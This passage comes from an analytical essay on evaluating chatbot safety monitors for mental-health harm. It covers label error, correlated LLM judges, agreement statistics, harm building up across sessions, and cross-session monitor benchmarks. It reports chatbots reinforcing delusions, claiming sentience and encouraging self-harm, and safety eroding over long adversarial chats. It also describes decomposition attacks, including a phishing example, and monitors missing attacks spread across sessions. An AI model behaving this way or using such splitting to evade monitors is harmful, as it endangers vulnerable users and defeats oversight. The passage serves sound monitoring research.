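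In the restricted part of DelusionEval, flags came in clusters. A reply that followed one flagged for a given behaviour was between 3.6 times (for claimed emotions) and 7.3 times (for attachment) as likely as an average reply to show that behaviour. Akpinar and colleagues take this as support for adding up flags over a conversation. It gives some support, but a fixed persona would produce the same pattern. Suppose one chatbot in ten plays a lover and claims emotions in a random half of its replies, while the other nine never claim any. The overall rate is 5% and the rate after a flagged reply is 50%, ten times as high, even though the behaviour doesn't build up in any conversation.

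The more basic objection is that nobody has shown that these behaviours predict injury. An affectionate chatbot may make one user dependent and help another through a hard time. The team concedes the point and warns against treating a flag as evidence that a particular user came to harm. It also chose the behaviours partly because they are easy to measure, so they may not be the ones that matter most. A recall of 0.76 means that the cascade finds about three quarters of the replies that show these behaviours, but nobody knows how many injured users it would find.

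### Labelling what happened to the user

Outcome labels would resolve that question. They record what operators and users care about, and they could show whether an affectionate reply is a risk factor or merely embarrassing. But a chat log doesn't contain them. A user who stops writing may have recovered, died, or switched to another app.

To measure outcomes, someone has to follow up with users through questionnaires, phone calls or medical records, and many will be out of reach. In the Sona study, clinicians reached fewer than half of the people who had triggered an alert, even though these were volunteers in a trial. Even complete follow-up doesn't show what caused the outcome. A student who hurts herself after talking to a chatbot might have done so anyway, so researchers need a comparison group. Akpinar and colleagues cite a randomised trial of extended chatbot use as an example of a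 study that measures outcomes directly, and note that such results arrive after any harm has accumulated.

Labelling alarms by outcome also makes a monitor look less accurate when its alarms prevent harm. If an alarm leads a counsellor to call and the call prevents an injury, the outcome is "no harm" and the alarm counts as false. To avoid this, evaluators would have to run the monitor for a while without anyone acting on its alarms, which is hard to defend when the alarms concern suicide.

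A reasonable compromise is to label behaviour in all the traffic and follow up a consenting subset of users to see which patterns precede bad outcomes. Akpinar and colleagues call linking behaviour to outcomes the most important work still to do.

### Writing the question down

Evaluators can avoid many of these confusions by writing out what they will count. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for this called SORT, which stands for subject, opportunity for harm, risk event and timeframe. Evaluators fill it in to form questions such as "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?"

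In their worked example, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, the opportunity is a conversation in which the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event is the chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. The goal is to find how many of these conversations include the risk event per calendar year. No public source gives this number, so the team estimated it from OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users, web traffic figures, and OpenAI's published shares of undesired replies.

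| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the opportunity for harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, the number of bad responses rose while each conversation became safer. The team classifies the trend as "mitigating", but gives that classification a probability of only 59%. The absolute numbers are even less reliable, because OpenAI measured its rates of undesired replies on conversations it had picked for being challenging, and the estimate applies those rates to every conversation about suicide on every chatbot.

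The result depends on what is counted as the risk event. The team searched the OECD's database of news reports and, after setting aside duplicates and general warnings, found one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. Chatbot harm in 2025 could therefore be put at four million or at four, depending on whether one counts replies or injuries that reached the news.

The search also shows how easily different kinds of labels get mixed up. When an LLM matched the question against another database, the AI Incident Database, it counted two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the jump came from two entries, one of which reported OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That figure counts disclosures by users rather than bad replies.

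A usable question for the university's monitor would be: of the sessions each term in which a student mentions self-harm, how many does the chatbot end without having given a crisis line? This specifies the unit, the denominator and the kind of label. It would also have helped in the Ash audit, where the disputed edge cases depended on whether a hotline given sessions later still counts. A validation also needs to specify who decides and what text they see, which the template does not cover.

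### What wrong labels do to sensitivity

Even a well-specified label can be wrong. When harm is rare, a small error rate in the labels can make a good monitor appear to perform very poorly.

Keep π, Se and Sp from the formula for predictive value, and let Se_R and Sp_R be the sensitivity and specificity of the reference standard. The sessions that the reference marks as harmful come from two sources. Some are harmful sessions that it recognises, a share π × Se_R of all traffic. The rest are harmless sessions that it mislabels, a share (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_R). Assume that the monitor and the reference err independently, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. The monitor then flags a fraction Se of the recognised sessions and 1 − Sp of the mislabelled ones. Dividing what it flags by everything marked as harmful gives the sensitivity that the evaluator will observe:

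apparent sensitivity = [π × Se_R × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_R) × (1 − Sp)] / [π × Se_R + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_R)]

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives this formula for medical tests. Take a base rate of 1%, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and counsellors whose labels have 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In 100,000 sessions:

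| | Sessions | Counsellors mark as harmful | Monitor flags, of those marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 1,000 | 900 | 810 |
| Truly harmless | 99,000 | 990 | 20 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,890 | 830 |

The evaluator sees that the monitor flagged 830 of the 1,890 sessions labelled harmful, and reports a sensitivity of 44%. The true figure is 90%. Counsellors wrongly labelled more than half of those sessions as harmful, so the evaluator counts the monitor's correct decisions not to flag them as misses.

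The apparent sensitivity is low almost entirely because the counsellors label some harmless sessions as harmful, which lowers the reference's specificity. If they found every harmful session but still mislabelled 1% of the harmless ones, the apparent sensitivity would only rise to 46%. If they mislabelled 0.1%, it would be 81%, and if they mislabelled none, it would be exactly 90% however many harmful sessions they overlooked. The base rate matters just as much. With the same monitor and the same counsellors, the apparent sensitivity is 86% when a fifth of sessions are harmful and 89% when half are. Most published tests have that sort of mix, so the problem hardly shows in them but does show in a random sample of live traffic.

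An evaluator who knows the reference's error rates can undo the distortion. Let *L* be the share of sessions that the reference marks as harmful, *F* the share that the monitor flags, and *B* the share where both happen. Sherwin's correction then simplifies to

true sensitivity = [*B* − (1 − Sp_R) × *F*] / [*L* − (1 − Sp_R)]

In the example, the formula again gives 90%, but a small error in the assumed specificity can change the result greatly. If the evaluator believes the counsellors' specificity is 98.5% when it is really 99%, the formula returns a sensitivity of 202%. Knowing the specificity that precisely would require a better reference standard, which the evaluator could use instead of the counsellors' labels.

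### When the monitor and the labels make the same mistakes

The derivation assumed independent errors. Shared errors push the other way and make a monitor look better than it is.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which a new test detects 80% of patients with typhoid, while the reference test detects half of them and has no false positives. Of 100 patients with typhoid, the reference test detects 50. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test detects 40 of those 50, and its apparent sensitivity is the correct 80%. If the tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients with typhoid, because both do well with the same easy cases, the new test detects 48 of the 50 and appears to be 96% sensitive.

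In the university example, suppose the monitor misses exactly the 100 harmful sessions that the counsellors miss, and flags all 990 harmless sessions that they label harmful. Its apparent sensitivity is then 100%. A monitor with a true sensitivity of 90% can therefore score 44% or 100% on the same traffic, depending only on how its errors overlap with those in the labels. Correction formulas help little here. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found that all the methods it compared performed poorly in its scenarios with dependent errors.

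When the same family of language models supplies both the monitor and the labels, the two are likely to share errors. Microsoft avoided the most serious form of this problem, testing the judge against its own labels, by using a human's labels for its final test. Human labelers can also share a monitor's errors, and ASTRA's coders may have done so because they worked from the monitor's own prompt.

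Choosing a labelling model from another company seems to do little to prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company matched more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in one question set and 7 in the other. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies.

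Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found much the same with recent judges. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

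For these three, the number of equivalent judges is 1.4. Picking the better response differs from labelling harm, although the correlation was no lower (0.60) on a set of safety comparisons. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the number of equivalent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8.

A panel of LLM judges is therefore less reliable than its size suggests. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports that a single judge agreed with human consensus slightly better than a jury did when scoring responses to users with signs of psychosis. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that even a different type of automated judge, built to make decisions rather than produce text, erred in the same places as the LLMs, so combining the two in a cascade gained little.

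LLM labels are still useful if people label a sample of the same material and measure the LLM judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction for these errors, similar to the Rogan–Gladen estimate of a base rate. The sample has to come from the system under study. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that calibrating a judge once and applying the result to several models can make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence.

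Overall agreement is not enough for such a check. The judge in VERA-MH matched clinicians' consensus about as well as clinicians matched one another. But the four judge models that Bentley and colleagues tried caught between 77% and 85% of the ratings that clinicians had put in the most serious category, "high potential for harm". Labels from these judges would miss roughly a fifth of the cases that are most important for a monitor to catch.

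### Do experts agree on what is harmful?

Expert raters sometimes barely agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute calibration session. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

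These numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement. An intraclass correlation is low whenever the responses are similar in quality, and the raters typically differed from their average by only about half a point. They disagreed most about responses on hallucinations and suicide (0.60 points) and least about responses on ADHD (0.46).

On the scale for whether the chatbot had been clear about its limits, though, two psychiatrists disagreed about what the policy should be. One gave 170 responses a 4 out of 5, and the other gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More raters or more training wouldn't resolve this disagreement, and averaging the scores to 3 would represent neither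 psychiatrist's view. The operator has to choose a rule, and checking for the reminder then doesn't require a psychiatrist.

That probably explains much of the contrast with VERA-MH, where clinicians agreed at 0.77 on an equally delicate subject. Bentley's team gave them a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot provided a valid round-the-clock crisis resource. All six raters also worked for the same company, and the team checked them for drift as they worked. Narrow items make labels repeatable, but high agreement can't show that the items capture harm. Even in VERA-MH, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

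### What a kappa value hides

Two raters who label almost everything harmless will agree almost all the time, even if they never pick out the same harmful session. Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this. With *P*ₒ for the observed agreement and *P*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance from how often each rater uses each label,

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

If two counsellors read the same 1,000 sessions and each marks 10 as harmful, chance agreement is 0.01² + 0.99², or 98.02%. The table also includes positive agreement, which is the share of their 20 "harmful" marks that fall on a session both chose, and Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement.

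| Sessions both mark as harmful | Raw agreement | Positive agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 0% | −0.01 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Kappa is a better measure than raw agreement here, but a single session changes it by 0.1. It also depends on the base rate of harm. Two counsellors who each have 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and err independently, would have a kappa of 0.80 if half the sessions were harmful and 0.42 if 1% were. A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters are poor or just that harm is rare, and we can't tell which from kappa alone.

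Published values show both difficulties. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, an LLM judge and human annotators had a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation and −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. The paper attributes the low values to the rarity of those two kinds, which may well be right, but the same values would appear if the judge had recognised none of them. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an LLM agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of counselling dialogues, but kappa was between 0.33 and 0.39. The dialogues came from categories of unsafe behaviour, so harmless ones were probably rare, and the low kappa may mean that the LLM was bad at recognising them.

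Some researchers switch from kappa to AC1 when one label is much more common than the others. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists judged whether each of 1,048 case notes held enough information for a diagnosis. They agreed on 90.4% of them, which gives a kappa of 0.59 and an AC1 of 0.87. But AC1 can be 0.98 for two people who never agree on a harmful session, as the first row of the table shows. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns that AC1 can be positive even when raters label at random, and recommends reporting positive and negative agreement for each label, along with how common the label is.

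Raw agreement percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance. The Star (2025) reported that experts who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If each expert had approved 85% of responses, chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement.

### Settling disagreements

At low base rates, the rule for resolving disagreements between raters can matter more than the raters themselves. An example is the monitor discussed earlier, with 90% sensitivity at a base rate of 1%, combined with counsellors who have 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity and make errors independently.

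| Rule for marking a session as harmful | Reference sensitivity | Reference specificity | Monitor's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counsellor decides | 90% | 99% | 44% |
| Either of two is enough | 99% | 98.0% | 31% |
| Both of two must agree | 81% | 99.99% | 89% |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 99.97% | 87% |

Counting a session as harmful if anyone objects to it gives the most misleading sensitivity figure, even though it seems cautious. Requiring both counsellors to agree gives a nearly correct figure but misses a fifth of the harmful sessions, so it would be a bad way to find people who need help. Using the majority label of three people works well both for estimating sensitivity and for finding harmful sessions.

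That advantage disappears if the raters share a blind spot or, like Jafari's psychiatrists, follow different rules. The majority label then shows only which view two of the panelists happened to hold. Bentley and colleagues tested for this by scoring their judge twice, against the majority and against the psychologist on each panel. The results were nearly identical, because the psychologist was outvoted in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one splits.

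The three clinicians were unanimous on 75% of ratings. An evaluator can score a monitor separately on the unanimous and the split cases without extra labelling. Missing a danger that all three clinicians saw is a failure of the monitor, but missing one that only a single clinician saw may only mean that the monitor's rating matched the other two.

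## How can harm build up over many sessions?

Harm can build up over many sessions in three ways. In repeated exposure, each session carries the same small risk, so a user's total risk grows with the number of sessions. In reinforcement, each session changes the user, or what the AI has stored about the user, in a way that makes later sessions riskier. In composition, each session is harmless on its own, but the combination causes harm. There is less evidence on all three than there appears to be, because several of the studies that researchers cite on long-term harm measured many turns of a single conversation rather than many sessions.

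### Exposure, reinforcement and composition

Repeated exposure is the easiest to calculate. If each session has a probability *p* of harming the user, and sessions are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them unharmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore

chance of at least one harmful session = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose 1 in 1,000 sessions with the university's chatbot goes badly wrong. A student who uses it once has a 0.1% chance of a bad session. The chance of at least one bad session rises to 4.9% over 50 sessions, 18% over 200 and 63% over 1,000, even though each session is equally risky. A monitor that judges one session at a time can catch this kind of harm, because each bad session is harmful by itself.

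The 18% figure is correct only if every student faces the same risk. Suppose instead that 1% of students have a 10% risk in every session and the rest have none. The average is still 0.1% per session, and 1,000 students with 200 sessions each would still have about 200 harmful sessions. But they would affect only 10 students, about 20 times each, instead of 181. An operator has to link sessions to users to tell these situations apart.

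With reinforcement, the per-session risk of harm grows. If it starts at 0.1% and each session raises it by 1% of its current value, it reaches 0.7% by session 200, and the chance of at least one harmful session by then is 47%. An evaluator who measured only users' first sessions would miss most of this risk.

Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, model growing dependence as five stages. The user first treats the chatbot as a tool, then attributes thoughts and feelings to it, then adapts to its apparent social role, then becomes attached to it in daily life, and finally lets it displace other people. The chance of moving between stages depends on the current stage, the user and the type of reply. Replies that encourage companionship make the next stage more likely, while protective replies make a return to an earlier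 stage more likely. The model explains clearly how reinforcement could work, but they tested it on simulated users, so it is not evidence that real people pass through these stages.

Reinforcement can also work through what the AI reads. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards. The user pasted the text into one conversation after another and kept refining it, until the chatbot claimed that the text had caused "emergent behavior". Each new session started with text developed in earlier ones, so this would have worked even in an app with no memory feature.

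In composition, sessions that are harmless on their own combine to cause harm, so there is no per-session risk to multiply. Suppose someone asks an AI in January for a polite reminder to update payroll details, in February for a web form that saves whatever people type, and in March for help formatting a list of staff addresses. Each request has an everyday use, but together they supply most of a phishing campaign. A reviewer who labelled each session harmless would be right every time. Composition can be accidental, as with the student who stopped taking her antidepressant, or deliberate, as in decomposition attacks. No experiment is needed to show that composition is possible, since anyone can write such a sequence, but invented sequences can't show how often real users do it.

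### When only the evidence builds up

Sometimes the harm is there from the start and only the evidence accumulates. Suppose a student is already thinking about suicide when she first opens the chatbot, but only hints at it. She says she isn't sleeping, mentions that she has given away her guitar, and asks what happens to student debt when someone dies. If each hint is twice as likely to come from a student in danger as from anyone else, and the hints are independent, ten of them raise the probability that she is in danger from 0.15% to 61%, even if her condition has not changed.

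A student who was already in danger in session one would have the same pattern of monitor scores as a student whom the chatbot is slowly making dependent. If the monitor raised no alarm in session one, it missed the danger to the first student, even if no monitor could have detected it from so little text. An alarm in that session would have been false for the second student, who was fine at that point. An evaluator therefore has to label when the harm began as well as whether it occurred. The first student needs a counsellor, while changing how the chatbot behaves may be enough to help the second.

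### Chat logs from people with delusions

Moore and colleagues analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some responded to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people with such experiences. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 20,600 messages and 250 conversations per person. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a minority must have been very long.

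Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, checked each message against 28 definitions, using the three previous messages as context. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and claims or suggestions of sentience in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot as after other messages, and over 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

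This looks like reinforcement, with the user and the chatbot encouraging each other, but the length analysis counts only the messages remaining in the current conversation. Although the logs span many sessions, the analysis does not measure whether the user came back the next day or held a belief more firmly a month later. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that romantic messages and claims of sentience could result from heavy engagement instead of causing it.

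Some of the labels are also unreliable. The language model agreed moderately with the human majority overall (a kappa of 0.57), but barely more than chance (0.08) on messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its abilities, one of the behaviours the team links to longer conversations.

Delusions appear in all 19 logs because the team left out logs that showed no sign of them. The study also has no comparison group of equally heavy users who came to no harm, and those users' chatbots may have flattered them just as much. The volume of messages alone could explain why every participant received at least one in which a chatbot misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Someone who receives 10,000 chatbot messages would almost certainly see one even if only 1 in 1,000 were of this kind.

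I find the individual histories more persuasive than the averages.

One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. Another came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, threatened its employees, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Journalists had investigated and corroborated some of the participants' stories. Histories like these describe change over time, but they can't show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

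Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests whether newer chatbots behave better, using 677 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals. Current chatbots still showed the behaviours that Moore's team had catalogued. The user's side of each history is fixed, so the test measures how a chatbot replies at a given point but can't show whether the person gets worse afterwards.

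### Safety late in a long conversation

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026) measured whether a chatbot's replies become less safe as a conversation goes on. It tested three open-weight models with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for an answer. Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

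For short conversations, the team had each speaker produce two alternative messages at every turn and explored every resulting branch up to the sixth reply. For long conversations, it sampled 2,500 for each combination of model and request and followed each one to the 51st reply.

| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
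| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Even a constant failure rate would make long conversations risky. If each reply independently had a 90% chance of being safe, fewer than 1 in 100 conversations would reach the 51st reply without an unsafe one. Here, however, later replies were much more likely to be unsafe than early ones, which is reinforcement within a conversation.

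Harsher requests don't seem to explain the decline, because Llama Guard generally rated the simulated user's messages as safer over time. Salmani and Lewis suspect that the model's earlier concessions, which stay in the text it reads, make further concessions more likely. They add that a message Llama Guard rates as safe can still serve a harmful goal indirectly, and that their study design can't separate the effect of length from that of repetition.

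The first-reply percentages appear to rest on 20 replies each, two from each of ten trees, so 90% has a confidence interval of 68% to 99%. The decline is far too large for this uncertainty to matter. A bigger concern is that Llama Guard 4 assigned the labels and no human checked them. The same classifier flagged none of the inappropriate replies in the SHIELD test, although that test concerned different harms. If it is also more likely to label a reply unsafe after a long adversarial exchange, part of the decline comes from the classifier rather than the chatbot.

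Salmani and Lewis introduce their experiment with real cases that lasted weeks or months, but each conversation in the experiment is a single session. A new session usually starts with an empty transcript, so earlier concessions would carry over only if the app stored them or the user pasted them back in. The experiment therefore supports monitoring whole conversations, but it provides little evidence on whether a user's tenth session is more dangerous than the first.

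### Trials that followed people for weeks

Two randomised trials followed the same people across sessions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by a team from MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The team randomly varied the type of chatbot and the type of conversation, and found no significant effect of either on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use it.

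The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not compare using a chatbot with not using one. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included such a group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants completed surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. Chatting with Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships.

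Within the chatbot group, people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their social lives. That impact could be helpful or harmful, because the scale measured only how far each answer was from neutral. The result is correlational, because the researchers did not assign anyone to see Replika as humanlike.

Neither trial rules out serious harm to a few people. If the 183 participants were split evenly, about 90 used Replika, and a simple comparison would often miss a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. Even if none of those 90 people became severely dependent, the true rate could still be about 3%, by the rule of three.

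The participants also used chatbots far less than the people in the delusion logs. Those in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged roughly 300 messages over four weeks, while the 19 users studied by Moore and colleagues averaged about 20,600 over longer periods. Participants who used a chatbot for ten minutes a day for 21 days spent three and a half hours on it in total. If reinforcement takes months of intense use, trials with three or four weeks of moderate use may end before reinforcement starts.

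| Study | Subjects | Followed people across sessions? |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 19 users who reported harm | Logs span sessions, but the length analysis stays within a conversation |
| *DelusionEval* | Chatbots given 18 users' past chats | No |
| Salmani and Lewis | Three models and a simulated user | No, one conversation of up to 51 replies |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 participants | Yes, for four weeks |
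| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 participants | Yes, for three weeks |

These differences can get lost when later papers cite the studies. Akpinar and colleagues, who built Microsoft's behaviour detectors, cite both the Fang team's trial and the Moore team's logs as evidence that psychological harm may emerge over extended conversations. The trial followed people for weeks but found no effect of the conditions it assigned. The logs come from people who had been harmed, and there is no comparison group.

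### Allegations in court

Families suing chatbot companies have described harm that built up over months. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used the role-play service Character.AI, died by suicide, and his mother sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida in October 2024. As Salmani and Lewis summarise the complaint, he formed an emotional attachment to a chatbot over several months, and the chatbot failed to redirect conversations about suicide and sometimes reinforced them.

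These are allegations from legal complaints, which give one side's account of what it intends to prove. Salmani and Lewis note that such accounts do not establish causation. Character.AI later announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18, but that policy change does not establish what caused a death either. Moore and colleagues report that two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations that included dependency, delusions and suicide.

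A company's moderation scores could help to test claims like these, since they would record how a user's messages changed over time. But a rising count of flagged messages may only reflect heavier use. Suppose a classifier flagged 4 of a user's messages per week in one month and 24 per week six months later. If the user's total rose from 200 messages a week to 1,200, the flagged share was 2% both times. The share itself could rise because the user had become more open about thoughts he already had, or because the company had updated its classifier.

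So rising scores would be much better evidence about whether the company had information that should have led it to act than about whether the chatbot made someone worse. They would not prove that the chatbot was the cause.

### Is heavy use a cause or a symptom?

A sceptic can explain most of the correlations without supposing that chatbots harm anyone. Lonely or distressed people may talk to chatbots more because they can't sleep or have nobody else to talk to. Suppose 20% of students are distressed, and half of them are heavy chatbot users, compared with 10% of the other students. A survey would then find that 56% of heavy users are distressed but only 12% of light users are, even if chatbots had no effect on mental health.

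Delusions also existed long before chatbots, and they often incorporate new technology. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper about patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, in some cases through invisible wires connected to the bed. With hundreds of millions of people using chatbots, some will develop delusions about them by coincidence. If just 1 in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would develop delusions in a given year anyway, that would be 90,000 people, many of whom might have chat logs full of their delusions.

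Case reports can't show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many similar users had no problem. Nineteen volunteers could come from a few hundred harmed users or from millions. Larger collections of reports have the same weakness. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums and found that difficulties with self-regulation were the most common concern. One of the forums is called r/ChatbotAddiction, so its members had already decided they had such a problem. The posts describe how people experience dependence, but they can't be used to estimate how many chatbot users become dependent.

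Someone who was already unwell before using a chatbot can still get worse because of its replies. In the logs, chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of the messages in which users disclosed suicidal thoughts. When users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots encouraged those thoughts in 33% of cases according to the paper's figure, or 17% according to its text. Most clinicians would call such replies dangerous even if the person was already ill. The trials' null results apply to moderate use over a few weeks, so they do not contradict the histories of people who talked to a chatbot for months.

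To separate cause from symptom, researchers would have to randomise a factor that sceptics think has no effect, such as a daily limit on use or whether the chatbot claims to have feelings, and follow people for months. Withholding a suspected harm is easier to justify ethically than exposing people to it. Such a trial would still need many participants, or participants at high risk, to detect effects on rare outcomes such as psychosis.

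Whether heavy use causes students' trouble or is only a symptom of it matters more for how the university responds than for what its monitor detects. Heavy use at three in the morning can help identify students in trouble even if it is only a symptom. But in that case, limiting those students to an hour a day would not make them better, and it could take away something that was helping them cope.

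## How well do monitors detect harm spread across sessions?

The little evidence available suggests that monitors do not reliably detect harm spread across sessions. In a benchmark from April 2026, the best of three monitor designs caught 19 of 26 attacks spread over many sessions. It caught only 6 of the 12 attacks that were not evident in any single session.

### Three designs

A monitor can judge each session alone, read a user's whole history at once, or keep a small memory of the most suspicious fragments and judge those together. The student who stops taking her antidepressant might have 60 sessions with the university's chatbot that term. In four of them, on separate evenings, she mentions in turn a missed dose, side effects, a break from whatever makes her foggy, and feeling clearer. The other 56 are about essays and housemates.

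A monitor that judges each session alone reads four harmless conversations and raises no alarm. This design is cheap, and it can discard each session after scoring it. But a better model would not necessarily help. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, applies a classical result to any monitor that reads a single transcript:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV(P₀, P₁)

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. P₀ and P₁ are the probability distributions of harmless and harmful transcripts. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of transcripts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the sessions of students who quietly stop their medication have the same distribution as everyone else's, TV is 0 and no single-session monitor can exceed 50% balanced accuracy, the same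 as random guessing. If TV is 0.2, the best possible balanced accuracy is 60%.

A model that reads all 60 sessions together sees the four relevant ones, but to raise an alarm it must pick them out and infer that "whatever makes me foggy" is the antidepressant. If it rereads the whole history after every session, it also has to process 1,830 sessions by the end of term instead of 60, unless it can reuse earlier computation.

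A bounded memory scores every message as it arrives, keeps the highest-scoring ones up to a fixed number, and gives only those to the model. Suppose the missed dose scores 4 out of 10, the side effects and the break score 3 each, and the essays score 1. The memory then contains the three remarks that matter, and the model reads them together. But the monitor has to score each remark before anyone knows what it will mean in combination with later ones. If the break from "whatever makes me foggy" scores 1, it never enters the memory, and the model sees only a missed dose and some side effects.

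### CSTM-Bench

In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) compared these designs on CSTM-Bench, a set of 54 invented histories. Each history involves an AI agent with one of seven roles, such as customer support, and a short written policy on what it may do. In 26 histories, someone spreads an attack over many sessions, with a different kind of attack in each history. Of the 28 benign histories, half contain ordinary work and half resemble an attack, for example because a long run of routine approvals ends with one more request for approval.

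Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the verdict in all three designs. The single-session judge flagged a history if it flagged any session in it. The whole-history reader received every message in order and gave one verdict at the end. In the bounded-memory design, a separate program turned each message into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured its distance from examples of requests that the policy allows. Messages whose distance exceeded a cutoff were stored in a memory that held up to 50, and Claude read only those.

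The benchmark has an original version and a reworded one. In the original, every attack had at least one session that revealed it. In the reworded version, the single-session judge no longer flagged 90 of the 113 sessions it had flagged in the original. The benign histories are identical in both versions.

| Design | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms, ordinary histories | False alarms, attack-like histories |
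|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 (21%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Whole history | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Bounded memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

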